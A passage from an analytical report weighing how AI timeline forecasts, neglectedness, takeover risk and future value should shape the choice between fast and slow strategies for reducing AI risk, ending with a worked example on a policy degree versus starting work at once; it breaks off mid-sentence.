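Returns can also fall more slowly if people work on many problems at once without knowing which are easiest. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of extra work fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that the effect matters much in practice. It arises because the simulated field runs out of problems, while real fields tend to find new ones.

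Some work barely has diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay, gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden, where the amount people remove is roughly proportional to what they are paid. If AI safety were like that, total effort would drop out of the first model, leaving 0.22 × 1.5, or 0.33, in favour of late AI.

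A commenter on that essay gives an example in which neglected work is nearly worthless. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have left almost no chance of success, because neither amount could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped. The commenter accepts logarithmic returns as a starting point for people who know little about a problem, but advises dropping that assumption when we know more.

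This matters for early AI. If alignment takes at least 10,000 researcher-years and an early deadline allows only 2,000, an extra researcher-year aimed at that scenario is worth nothing, however neglected the scenario is. Benson-Tilsen holds something close to this view about the next 15 years. Anyone who agrees with him should not apply Cotton-Barratt's factor of ten to alignment research, though other work, such as persuading governments to pause AI development, could still be more valuable because it is neglected.

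### Rerunning the models in 2026

The probability ratio of 0.22 is far out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that fit Cotton-Barratt's periods quite well. In April and May, a panel of AI experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

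If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 41% of it falls before 2046 and 56% between 2046 and 2096. (The 80% applies to both periods and cancels.) The new ratio is:

0.41 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.73

With the other inputs from 2015 unchanged, the first model gives 0.73 × 1.5 × 10, or about 11, and the second gives 0.73 × 3, or about 2.2, so both now favour early AI.

But "early" in these figures means any time in the next 20 years, which includes the date when many slow strategies would finish. Cotton-Barratt put the boundary where he thought the best strategies would change, and said that others could move it. Someone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one might put it five years away. If we spread the first 25% evenly over the years to 2039, only about 10% of the probability falls in the next five years:

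| Source of probabilities | "Early" means within | Probability ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 20 years | 0.73 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 5 years | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.33 |

With the nearer boundary, the models again give conflicting results, much as they did in 2015. The last row is only a rough guide because moving the boundary also changes the effort and relevance ratios.

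The panel's dates may well be too late, because Todd found that experts have recently underestimated AI progress. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. Lifland and colleagues expect far earlier dates than the panel. Someone closer to their view might put 60% on the next five years and 30% on the following decades. That gives a ratio of 2, and the models would favour early AI by factors of 30 and 6.

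### What else has changed since 2015

The other inputs have probably changed too. Work done now is likely to be more relevant to AI that arrives early than work done in 2015 was, when nobody knew what kind of system to prepare for. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of the current leading companies will probably have done it, in a world much like today's. Researchers can therefore test their ideas on models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. If AI takes until 2045, it may work quite differently from today's models. A relevance ratio of 3, the highest anyone gave Cotton-Barratt, now looks reasonable.

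The ratio of total effort is harder to judge. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people working on AI risk, at 10% to 25% a year. If effort on AI safety keeps growing at 10%, the total over the next 15 years will be about 5 times the total over the next 5. At 25%, it will be about 13 times. But work already done counts towards both totals. If it amounts to five years of effort at the present rate, the ratios fall to about 3 and 9. Forethought also expects governments and other institutions to spend more on the problem if they have longer to notice it, which would raise the ratio again.

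AI could do much of the work. Forethought expects a slower transition if AI comes later, perhaps with a long period in which people can hire large numbers of AI workers that they can control. This would add greatly to the late total and make each extra year of human work less valuable. The same could happen on a smaller scale before an early deadline. Suppose people contribute 10 units of effort in the early scenario and 100 in the late one, and AI adds 1,000 to each. The late total falls from 10 times the early total to about 1.1 times, and extra human work in the early scenario loses nearly all of its advantage over extra work in the late one.

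The past-effort ratio, which matters only in the second model, has probably fallen. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought most past work had been aimed at late AI. Since then, many researchers have studied existing language models, and that work is mostly relevant to early AI. If the two scenarios have now received equal amounts of work, the second model gives 0.73 with the 20-year boundary and 0.11 with the 5-year one. Both results would again favour late AI, even though early AI has become much more likely.

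The right ratio can also differ between money and labour. Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people if AI comes soon, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new projects could start and new researchers could train. An experienced researcher who can begin at once may therefore have much more leverage in the early scenario, while a donor may have little more, or even less.

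### Ord on nearsightedness and growth

Ord's 2014 essay gives another reason the value of work depends on the deadline. Early research may miss its target, a problem he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She could have achieved more by working later, with better tools and information. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

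Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Education and political influence can make a person more effective for the rest of their career, and a better-run organisation keeps its advantage for years. Ord calls this self-improvement. Money can grow through investment, and a movement can grow as its members recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Correcting a mistaken course is also more useful before many people have followed it. He thought that using labour for growth or to find a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If he was measuring both kinds of early work against later research, an hour spent on growth in 2014 was worth more than 100 hours of specific research that year.

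That difference depends on a distant deadline. At 25% growth a year, one person's contribution grows tenfold in about 10 years, and at 10% in about 24. Over the 25 to 35 years Ord assumed, a tenfold gain was realistic even with modest growth. Over five years, the same rates multiply a contribution by only 3.1 and 1.6. A movement's growth also slows once the people most easily interested have joined, and Ord warned that recruiting too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

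It becomes easier to tell which research will be useful as AI gets closer, so the case for early growth and the case against early research are both weaker if AI is coming soon. Someone who expects AI in five years has good reason to study today's models, while someone who expects it in 30 should still worry that today's research will prove irrelevant, and should prefer to build skills, money or influence that people can use on whatever turns out to matter.

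Growth can't replace research entirely, even with a distant deadline. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about doing it attracts people who like to talk. Ord allowed for some early research to show whether a risk was credible and to win academic attention.

Slow strategies therefore differ in how badly nearsightedness affects them. Foundational research on AI safety is quite vulnerable, because 20 years of work may rest on a mistaken idea of what AI will be like. A PhD or a senior government post is more flexible. Reprogenetics should be one of the least affected, since the exceptionally able people it produced could choose which problems to work on once they grew up.

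### The effect on a slow strategy

We can now correct the comparison between a fast strategy and a slow one. Suppose the deadline has a 40% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late. A fast strategy adds one unit of useful work in either case, and a slow one adds five units but only if the deadline is late. Without any adjustment, their values are:

Fast: (0.40 × 1) + (0.60 × 1) = 1

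Slow: 0.60 × 5 = 3

The slow strategy is three times as good. Now suppose that each unit of work does ten times as much good in the early scenario:

Fast: (0.40 × 10) + (0.60 × 1) = 4.6

Slow: 0.60 × 5 = 3

The fast strategy is now about 50% better. The two strategies would be equal if work did six times as much good in the early scenario. Cotton-Barratt's medians from 2015 imply a factor of 15 (1.5 × 10), which would clearly favour the fast strategy. With square-root returns, the factor is just under 5, so the slow strategy is better.

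This calculation assumes that both strategies add to the same pool of work, and that the pool will be larger if the deadline is later. Some slow strategies add to a much smaller pool. If AI takes 30 years, thousands of people may join alignment research, but reprogenetics could stay small if every funder turns it down for being too slow. A project to speed up reprogenetics would then be neglected even in the late scenario, so its supporters should not apply the full discount for crowding. They should still apply some of it, because the children it produced would join alignment research after others had already had 30 years to find the easier answers.

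## Adjusting for how much is at stake in each scenario

Neglectedness affects how much a unit of work lowers the risk in a given scenario. But lowering the risk by one percentage point is not equally valuable in every scenario, because humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and still have a poor future. If that outcome is more likely in some scenarios than in others, a planner should also consider how good the future would be if humanity survived.

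### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

In Forethought's note on short timelines, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor separate two ways of helping. People can lower the chance of an AI takeover. They can also improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for instance by making it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI. The two kinds of work are worth:

*lowering takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover*

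*improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding takeover*

MacAskill and Taylor measure value on a scale from 0, for a future after a takeover, to 1, for the best future people could achieve. Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding takeover, and a future without takeover is worth 0.3. Lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003, to expected value. Raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.007, which is more than twice as much. Success on either problem is worth more if the other is likely to be solved too.

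### What a future without takeover is worth

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that four things must go right to reach such a future. Each probability below assumes that there has been no takeover and that everything in the rows above has gone right:

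| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
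| **Product, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. Values are good enough if people who thought them through carefully would want something close to the best future. The last row covers people who fix their values too early, and groups with different values who fail to strike bargains that suit them all.

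On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes by 2035 as it is if automation comes by 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21). On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. The 2035 scenario is worth 1.93 times as much as the 2045 scenario on Taylor's figures and 1.58 times as much on MacAskill's. However, Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157 rather than 0.14, so her ratio for 2035 to 2045 should be about 1.75.

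Taylor's reasoning about power shows why the middle date comes out best. She considers which country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all the others. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of this, with a 22% risk of a coup if it happens, and China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration:

(0.85 × 0.22) + (0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.24

By 2045 the American part of this risk has fallen from 19 percentage points to about 2, because AI progress is likely to be slower and institutions better prepared. But the Chinese part has risen from 5 points to 25. In 2035 the two parts total about 20 points, slightly less than at either of the other dates.

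But nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the last two rows. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his in the last row. Someone who thinks that most of the value lies in surviving without a dictatorship, and doesn't need a near-best future, could stop after the first two rows. Taylor's products would then be 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71, too close together to influence a choice of strategy.

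They also warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 scenario look best. Taylor would have reached that result if she had raised her last two figures for 2027 from 57% and 50% to 66% and 57%. Both first expected later scenarios to have better futures, but changed their minds partly because a Chinese lead becomes more likely with time. They consider the numbers secondary to their main point, which is that the value of the future needs to be counted at all.

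Even modest ratios can matter in a close comparison. Take again the fast strategy worth 4.6 and the slow one worth 3, where the slow one helps only if the deadline is late and work does ten times as much good if it is early. Suppose "early" means 2027 and "late" means 2035. On MacAskill's ratio, we multiply everything achieved in the late scenario by 1.54:

Fast: 4 + (0.6 × 1.54) ≈ 4.9

Slow: 3 × 1.54 ≈ 4.6

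The fast strategy's lead almost disappears. But if "late" means 2045, MacAskill estimates that a future without takeover is worth about the same as in 2027, and Taylor estimates that it is worth only two thirds to three quarters as much. The slow strategy then falls clearly behind again, so the adjustment favors strategies that take about ten years over those that take twenty.

### Which work suits which scenario

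MacAskill and Taylor conclude that a person who could lower takeover risk by 1 point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, and should therefore focus on early scenarios. They doubt that donors could, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry, and suggest that donors focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

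For work on improving the future, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios around 2045, because people are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have longer to prepare. A later transition would probably also be slower, which would help. Many plans for preventing takeover rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, and these plans work less well if capabilities jump quickly. The main argument for focusing on earlier scenarios is that today's AI may be unusually safe. It learns from human writing and so understands human values well, whereas a later kind of AI might learn mostly by winning strategy games.

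Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the early scenario and 85% in the late one. An improvement to the future then has to be about 1.4 times (0.85 ÷ 0.60) as large in the early scenario to be worth as much. It might well be that large, because people who worry about AI safety have close links with the leading companies today and would probably have less influence over a government project, or over Chinese companies, in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether the possible improvement grows or shrinks with time, which makes this the weakest of their recommendations.

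If takeover is less likely in late scenarios, how heavily a planner should discount a slow strategy depends on its purpose. The better odds make a 15-year effort to build institutions that prevent coups more valuable, but they may leave less for a 15-year alignment project to do.

### Aiming where the risk is, or where success is possible

Delaney (2026), in *What timelines to act on*, describes two arguments that lead to opposite conclusions. He calls the first "firefighting". If the overall risk is low, most of it probably comes from unusually early scenarios, so people who want to reduce it should aim there. Imagine a 25% chance of an early deadline, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance of a late one, with a 2% risk:

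Early: 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points

Late: 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 percentage points

Five sixths of the risk is in the early scenario, even though that scenario is only a third as likely as the other.

The second argument, which applies if the risk is very high, is that effort should go to late scenarios, where people could still succeed. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) takes its title from card games, where an out is a card that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. A good player plans around drawing an out, even if that is unlikely, instead of trying to lose by less. Benson-Tilsen uses the same phrase in the *FAQ*. He sees few outs if AGI comes within five years, unless alignment turns out to be easy. He counts this against work aimed at that scenario, though he still wants people to try.

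Both arguments can be correct, depending on how hard the problem is. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while people have done far too little work, rises steeply once they have done roughly enough, and then levels off near 100%. One such curve is:

*chance of success = E⁴ ÷ (E⁴ + D⁴)*

Here *E* is the total work done by the deadline, and *D* is the difficulty, measured as the amount of work that gives an even chance of success. The fourth power is an arbitrary choice that makes the curve fairly steep. This curve suits someone who thinks the difficulty is probably close to *D*, whereas Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule assumes that every tenfold range of difficulty is equally likely.

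Suppose, as before, that people will have put in 2,000 person-years by an early deadline and 20,000 by a late one. The table shows how much another 100 person-years would add to the chance of success in each scenario:

| Difficulty (person-years) | Success if early | Success if late | Gain if early (points) | Gain if late (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 4.9 | 0.0002 |
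| 5,000 | 2.5% | 99.6% | 0.52 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 94% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.002 | 0.50 |

In the top row, people will almost certainly solve the problem if they have time, so extra work matters only if the deadline is early, as in the firefighting case. In the bottom row, the early scenario is hopeless and the late one could go either way, so extra work does over 200 times as much good in the late one. If the two scenarios are equally likely, extra work does more good in the late one once the difficulty exceeds about 8,500 person-years.

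The second row shows why an early scenario shouldn't be dismissed just because the odds look terrible. People have only a 2.5% chance of success there, yet extra work does more than 60 times as much good as in the late scenario, where success is nearly assured without it. Playing to one's outs, which here means focusing on the late scenario, makes sense only if success there is also in real doubt.

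The probability of each scenario also matters, but mainly near the tipping point. At a difficulty of 10,000, someone who is 80% sure of an early deadline should slightly prefer to aim early (0.8 × 0.034 versus 0.2 × 0.11). At 20,000, the same person should still aim late, by a factor of more than 50.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the problem is harder still, and doubts that people of present ability could solve alignment even in 50 years. If the difficulty is 100,000 person-years and 20,000 have been done by the late deadline, the chance of success is 0.16%, and another 100 person-years adds only 0.003 percentage points. Ordinary work then looks hopeless in both scenarios. But if enhanced people contributed the equivalent of 80,000 person-years of ordinary research, the chance would rise to 50%. At the flat bottom of the curve, only a very large contribution can raise the chance much, which favours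 slow strategies with enormous potential over modest ones of any speed.

That reasoning depends on being right about the difficulty. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that it is 20,000 person-years but gives a 10% chance that it is only 2,000. The average gains from another 100 person-years are:

Early: (0.9 × 0.002) + (0.1 × 4.9) ≈ 0.49

Late: (0.9 × 0.50) + (0.1 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.45

If the two scenarios are equally likely, even this pessimist has slightly more to gain from working on the early one, because that work would be so valuable if the problem proved easy. A commenter under Ladish's essay similarly argues that in games, ordinary good play usually beats a desperate gamble if one of the player's outs is that the position isn't as bad as it looks. Others add that card players can list their outs, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Ladish agrees that people shouldn't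 bet on one unlikely scheme, and expects them to spend much of their time looking for outs.

Delaney thinks the reasons for aiming early are a bit stronger overall, and suggests acting on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which you think AGI is 30% likely to have arrived. That date is about 2033 on Ord's forecast for transformative AI. Using it as a fixed deadline would rule out every ten-year project, but Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory we should weigh the effects of our actions across all timelines. He also suggests that people specialise, with staff at AI companies aiming early and school pupils aiming late, even if they agree about the probabilities.

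### Are riskier scenarios better places to work?

Greenblatt, in his reply to Ord, argues that most people should focus on early scenarios, partly because they are riskier. A scenario with a 40% risk of catastrophe has more risk to remove than one with a 5% risk. He also thinks it is easier to design work for a world much like today's, and that people reason better about dangers that feel close and concrete. tlevin gives scenarios before 2029 three times the weight, both for these reasons and because they are neglected.

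The S-shaped curve supports the argument about risk up to a point. If *p* is the chance of success, each extra unit of work adds:

*4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ E*

Ignoring differences in *E*, which measure neglectedness, work does five times as much good at a risk of 40% as at 5%, because *p* × (1 − *p*) rises from 0.048 to 0.24. At 99%, it is 0.01, so work does less good than at 5%. Greenblatt is therefore right about the effect of risk if early scenarios are dangerous but winnable. He and Benson-Tilsen could agree on this formula and disagree only about *p*.

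Higher takeover risk always lowers the value of work on improving the future, because that work matters only if people avoid a takeover. If the risk is 40% in the early scenario and 5% in the late one, a given improvement is worth 0.60 in the early scenario for every 0.95 in the late one. Greenblatt says this is the counterargument he has most sympathy for. It would overturn his recommendation if a large share of all work should aim at better futures and such work has more leverage in late scenarios. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain about both.

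### When the danger continues after success

So far, this report has treated saving the world from AI as saving the whole future. But humanity could survive AI and soon go extinct from another cause. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much this matters. Its simplest model assumes that every century of human existence is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction.

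If people avert a catastrophe this century, they gain this century, then probably the next one, then perhaps the one after that. With a risk of 20% per century, the expected gain is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to 5 centuries. In general it is 1/*r*. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth:

With a 20% risk: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries

With a 2% risk: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 centuries

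Averting a given amount of risk is therefore less valuable when risk is high, although many people who work on existential risk assume the opposite. Removing a fixed share of this century's risk, such as a tenth, is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A tenth of a 20% risk is ten times as many percentage points as a tenth of a 2% risk, but each point is worth a tenth as much, so the gain is 0.1 centuries in both cases.

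Future centuries may be far more valuable than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad finds that this raises the value of reducing existential risk most for optimists, who think the risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at a constant risk of 20% per century, but nearly 50,000 times as much at 0.2%.

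The best answer to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. Many people who think the present risk is high, including Ord, believe humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Thorstad agrees that this could make preventing extinction enormously valuable, but only if the perils end soon. With a 20% risk per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten and only 0.1 if they last fifty. He compares humanity's situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

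Thorstad doubts that the perils will end so quickly. He argues that later technology will probably be more destructive than ours, and that the hope of humanity growing wiser is too vague to justify expecting a huge fall in risk. He also objects to a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. In Thorstad's view, new technology causes most of the risk, rather than consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perils by managing the other risks. For someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI, that is often the main reason to expect a long future, so his criticism omits the argument most relevant here.

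Continuing risk affects a strategy that pays off decades from now in two ways. Suppose an alignment project takes 30 years, and other dangers carry a yearly extinction risk of either 0.2% or 2%:

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Chance of escaping them for 30 years | Expected years gained by averting an AI catastrophe then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.94 | 500 | 471 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 50 | 27 |

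The higher risk makes the project about 17 times less valuable. Most of that loss, a factor of ten, comes from the shorter future after success, which would reduce the value of a two-year project just as much. Only the lower chance of surviving the other dangers for 30 years is a reason to prefer the two-year project. A planner whose hazard rate already includes other catastrophes has accounted for that lower chance and shouldn't count it again.

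High continuing risk can favour slow strategies if their effects last. In the earlier example of a 20% risk in every century, the expected future is four centuries, after allowing for the chance of extinction in this one. A fast strategy that halves the risk this century and then stops working adds half a century. A slow strategy that does nothing this century but halves the risk in every later one adds four centuries. Thorstad doubts that anything done today could lower the risk in the very distant future. But even if the slow strategy worked for only three centuries, it would add about 1.1 centuries, roughly twice as much as the fast one. Stable institutions might have such a lasting effect, and so might greater human intelligence if it makes people safer overall. A technique for aligning one generation of AI systems probably would not.

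## Worked example: a two-year degree or an immediate start

Someone who wants to work on AI policy could start either a two-year master's in public policy or an entry-level policy job in January 2027. In June 2026, Trevor Levin (tlevin) worked through four versions of this choice, and the answer changed as he went. Levin makes grants for US AI policy work at Coefficient Giving and was once a student in Harvard's joint law and public policy programme.

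Levin assumes that the degree increases a person's impact by 40% in each year of work. He also assumes that this benefit ends after 2036, when the rest of their career will count for more than the degree, and that their impact is otherwise the same every year. He calls this a dramatic oversimplification.

### From one date to many

The first version uses a single deadline, the end of 2033. Someone who starts work in 2027 has seven years before then, while someone who takes the degree first has five years at 1.4 times the impact. Five times 1.4 is seven, so the two options tie.

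Other deadlines break the tie. The figures below count years of work at the level of someone without the degree:

| Deadline at the end of | Start now | Degree first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2030 | 4 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| 2033 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2036 or later | 10 | 11.2 | +1.2 |

For the second version, Levin spreads the probability over four-year periods that roughly match presidential terms, and the degree barely wins. An invented distribution with the same median shows how this can happen. Suppose the deadline has a 15% chance of falling in 2027 or 2028, 35% in 2029 to 2033, 10% in 2034 to 2036 and 40% later. If the probability is even within each period, the average differences are −1, −1, +0.6 and +1.2 years:

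(0.15 × −1) + (0.35 × −1) + (0.10 × 0.6) + (0.40 × 1.2) = +0.04

A very early deadline weakens the case for the degree less than one might expect, because it also reduces the value of starting work immediately. If AI takes over in mid-2027, the person who went straight to work will have had only six months to do any good.

The margin is so small that the better choice depends on whose forecast is used. Taking the degree is about 6% better than starting at once on Ord's forecast from March 2026, but about 6% worse on Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it that month.

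### When the important decisions are made

The first two versions treat work after the deadline as worthless and every year before it as equally valuable. In the third, Levin replaces the deadline with a distribution of decision importance, which gives the share of important decisions about AI that falls in each period. He thinks people have probably made some of these decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction, and if humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use what AI can do.

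He takes the figures from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% after 2036. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of AI capabilities, which include a median of about 2031 for fully automated AI research.

A simple rule, which is a reconstruction and not Levin's own calculation, gives the same verdicts as his last two versions. The student gives up the whole weight of the first period and gains 40% of the weight of the next two:

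Lost: 15

Gained: 0.40 × (25 + 20) = 18

The degree now wins more clearly, by 63 points to 60, because its benefit lasts for eight years. Levin instead explains the result by saying that the years after 2028 are more important than 2027 and 2028. That is true of 2029 to 2032 as a whole, but not necessarily of each year. If all of the first 15 points belong to 2027 and 2028, each of those years is worth 7.5 points, while each year from 2029 to 2032 is worth 6.25.

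Some of those 15 points may fall in the second half of 2026, when neither option could have had any effect. If 3 of them do, the student gives up only 12, and the degree's lead grows.

### Adding leverage

The fourth version asks how much a person's work can affect the decisions in each period. Levin gives three times the normal weight to scenarios before 2029, because they are more neglected and easier to plan for, and a third of the normal weight to those after 2036. He then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

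| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

He calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". By the same rule, the student now gives up 44 points and gains only 0.40 × (24 + 19), or about 17. Starting at once does about 43% more good than taking the degree. Levin compares starting at once to turning up at a fire immediately with a weaker hose.

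This result depends entirely on the weight of 3. The weight of a third has no effect, since the degree brings no benefit after 2036. Even if the benefit never ended, the student would gain only about 23 points before rescaling and lose 45.

### How easily the answer changes

The degree is worth taking when:

*boost × importance in 2029–2036 > early weight × importance before 2029*

With Greenblatt's figures and a 40% boost, the two sides are equal when the early weight is 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2. Someone who thinks that work before 2029 counts even 25% more than later work should start at once. Other weights need other boosts:

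| Weight on work before 2029 | Boost at which the degree breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 40% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 100% |

With the threefold weight, the degree would have to double a person's yearly impact. It might do so for some careers, because many think tanks and US government agencies expect a master's, and someone without one may never get the job they want. Some careers in Congress don't require one, so a person choosing between these paths would need to estimate the boost separately for each.

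The answer is just as sensitive to Greenblatt's 15%. If that share rose above about 17.5%, with the others shrinking in proportion, starting immediately would be the better choice even without leverage weights. That change would be small compared with his recent revision. In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 and described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

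Levin's post also came out before METR's report on Anthropic, to which Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while our student would still be in class. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Earlier AI doesn't bring every important decision forward by the same amount, because people who kept control would still have choices to make afterwards. But if the share of important decisions falling before 2029 doubled to 30%, the student would lose 30 points and gain about 15, again without any leverage weights.

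Mowshowitz also objects to plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and to plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback if it doesn't. The degree is the first kind. An immediate start avoids both problems if the job teaches skills that would still be useful in 2032, but a temporary post on a campaign for a single bill might leave no fallback.

### Where the weights came from

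Levin took the leverage weights from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, using the median answers to a slightly different question. He calls this crude and says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong", but he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. The median also doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed a great deal in 2015.

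As a rough check, Cotton-Barratt's medians imply that work is 15 times as valuable in the early scenario as in the late one, and the midpoints of his two periods are 35 years apart. If leverage falls by the same proportion every year, it falls by a factor of about 1.5 over five years, which is roughly the gap between the middle of 2027–2028 and the middle of 2029–2036. The student would then lose 22 points and gain 18. With square-root returns to research instead of logarithmic ones, the factor is about 1.25 and the two options nearly tie. A weight of 3 implies a much steeper fall in leverage than either factor, ninefold per decade.

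Another problem is that Levin's reasons for the weight concern scenarios in which transformative AI arrives before 2029, but he applies it to decisions made before 2029. A law passed in 2027 might matter mainly because AI arrives in 2034, when many more people will have worked on the problem. And if AI arrives in 2028, some decisions made in 2030 belong to the neglected scenario and deserve the higher weight.

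Suppose 5 of the first 15 points belong to scenarios where AI comes later, and 10 of the next 45 belong to scenarios where it has already come. The sums become:

Lost: (10 × 3) + (5 × 1) = 35

Gained: 0.40 × ((10 × 3) + (35 × 1)) = 26

The degree still loses, but by a much smaller margin than 45 to 18, its result before rescaling.

Levin's reasons for the weight also leave out how good the future would be if humanity survived. In Forethought's two sets of estimates, a future without takeover is 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. If we divide the early weight by those ratios, the student loses 29 to 35 points by taking the degree and gains 18. This correction alone doesn't make the degree the better choice, but combined with the previous one it would make the choice very close.

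### A degree compared with research for late scenarios

Levin leaves room for taking a master's, which he points out is a fairly flexible investment. A graduate who enters government in 2029 will find more people already working on AI, so one more person will make less difference, but they can work on whatever the problem has become by then. A researcher who spends 2027 and 2028 preparing for AI in 2035 faces the same crowding, and must also guess which companies, countries and techniques will matter. If the guess is wrong, the work may be useless.

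This suggests that the weight of 3 counts too heavily against the degree, because part of it reflects the difficulty of planning for a distant situation. Suppose neglectedness accounts for a factor of 2 and easier planning for a factor of 1.5. Only the first should count against the degree, so the student would lose 30 points instead of 45, which is still more than the 18 gained.

The full weight does apply to the researcher. One project might help only with decisions before 2029, and another only with decisions in 2033 to 2036. On decision importance alone, the late project is the better choice if it is more than three quarters as effective as the early one (15 ÷ 20). With the leverage weights, it has to be more than 2.25 times as effective (45 ÷ 20).

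### Changing the length or date of the degree

The two options that Levin compares are not the only ones. Suppose a one-year master's gives the same 40% boost, and the first period's weight is split evenly between 2027 and 2028. The student then gives up only 2027, and even with the threefold weight the total is:

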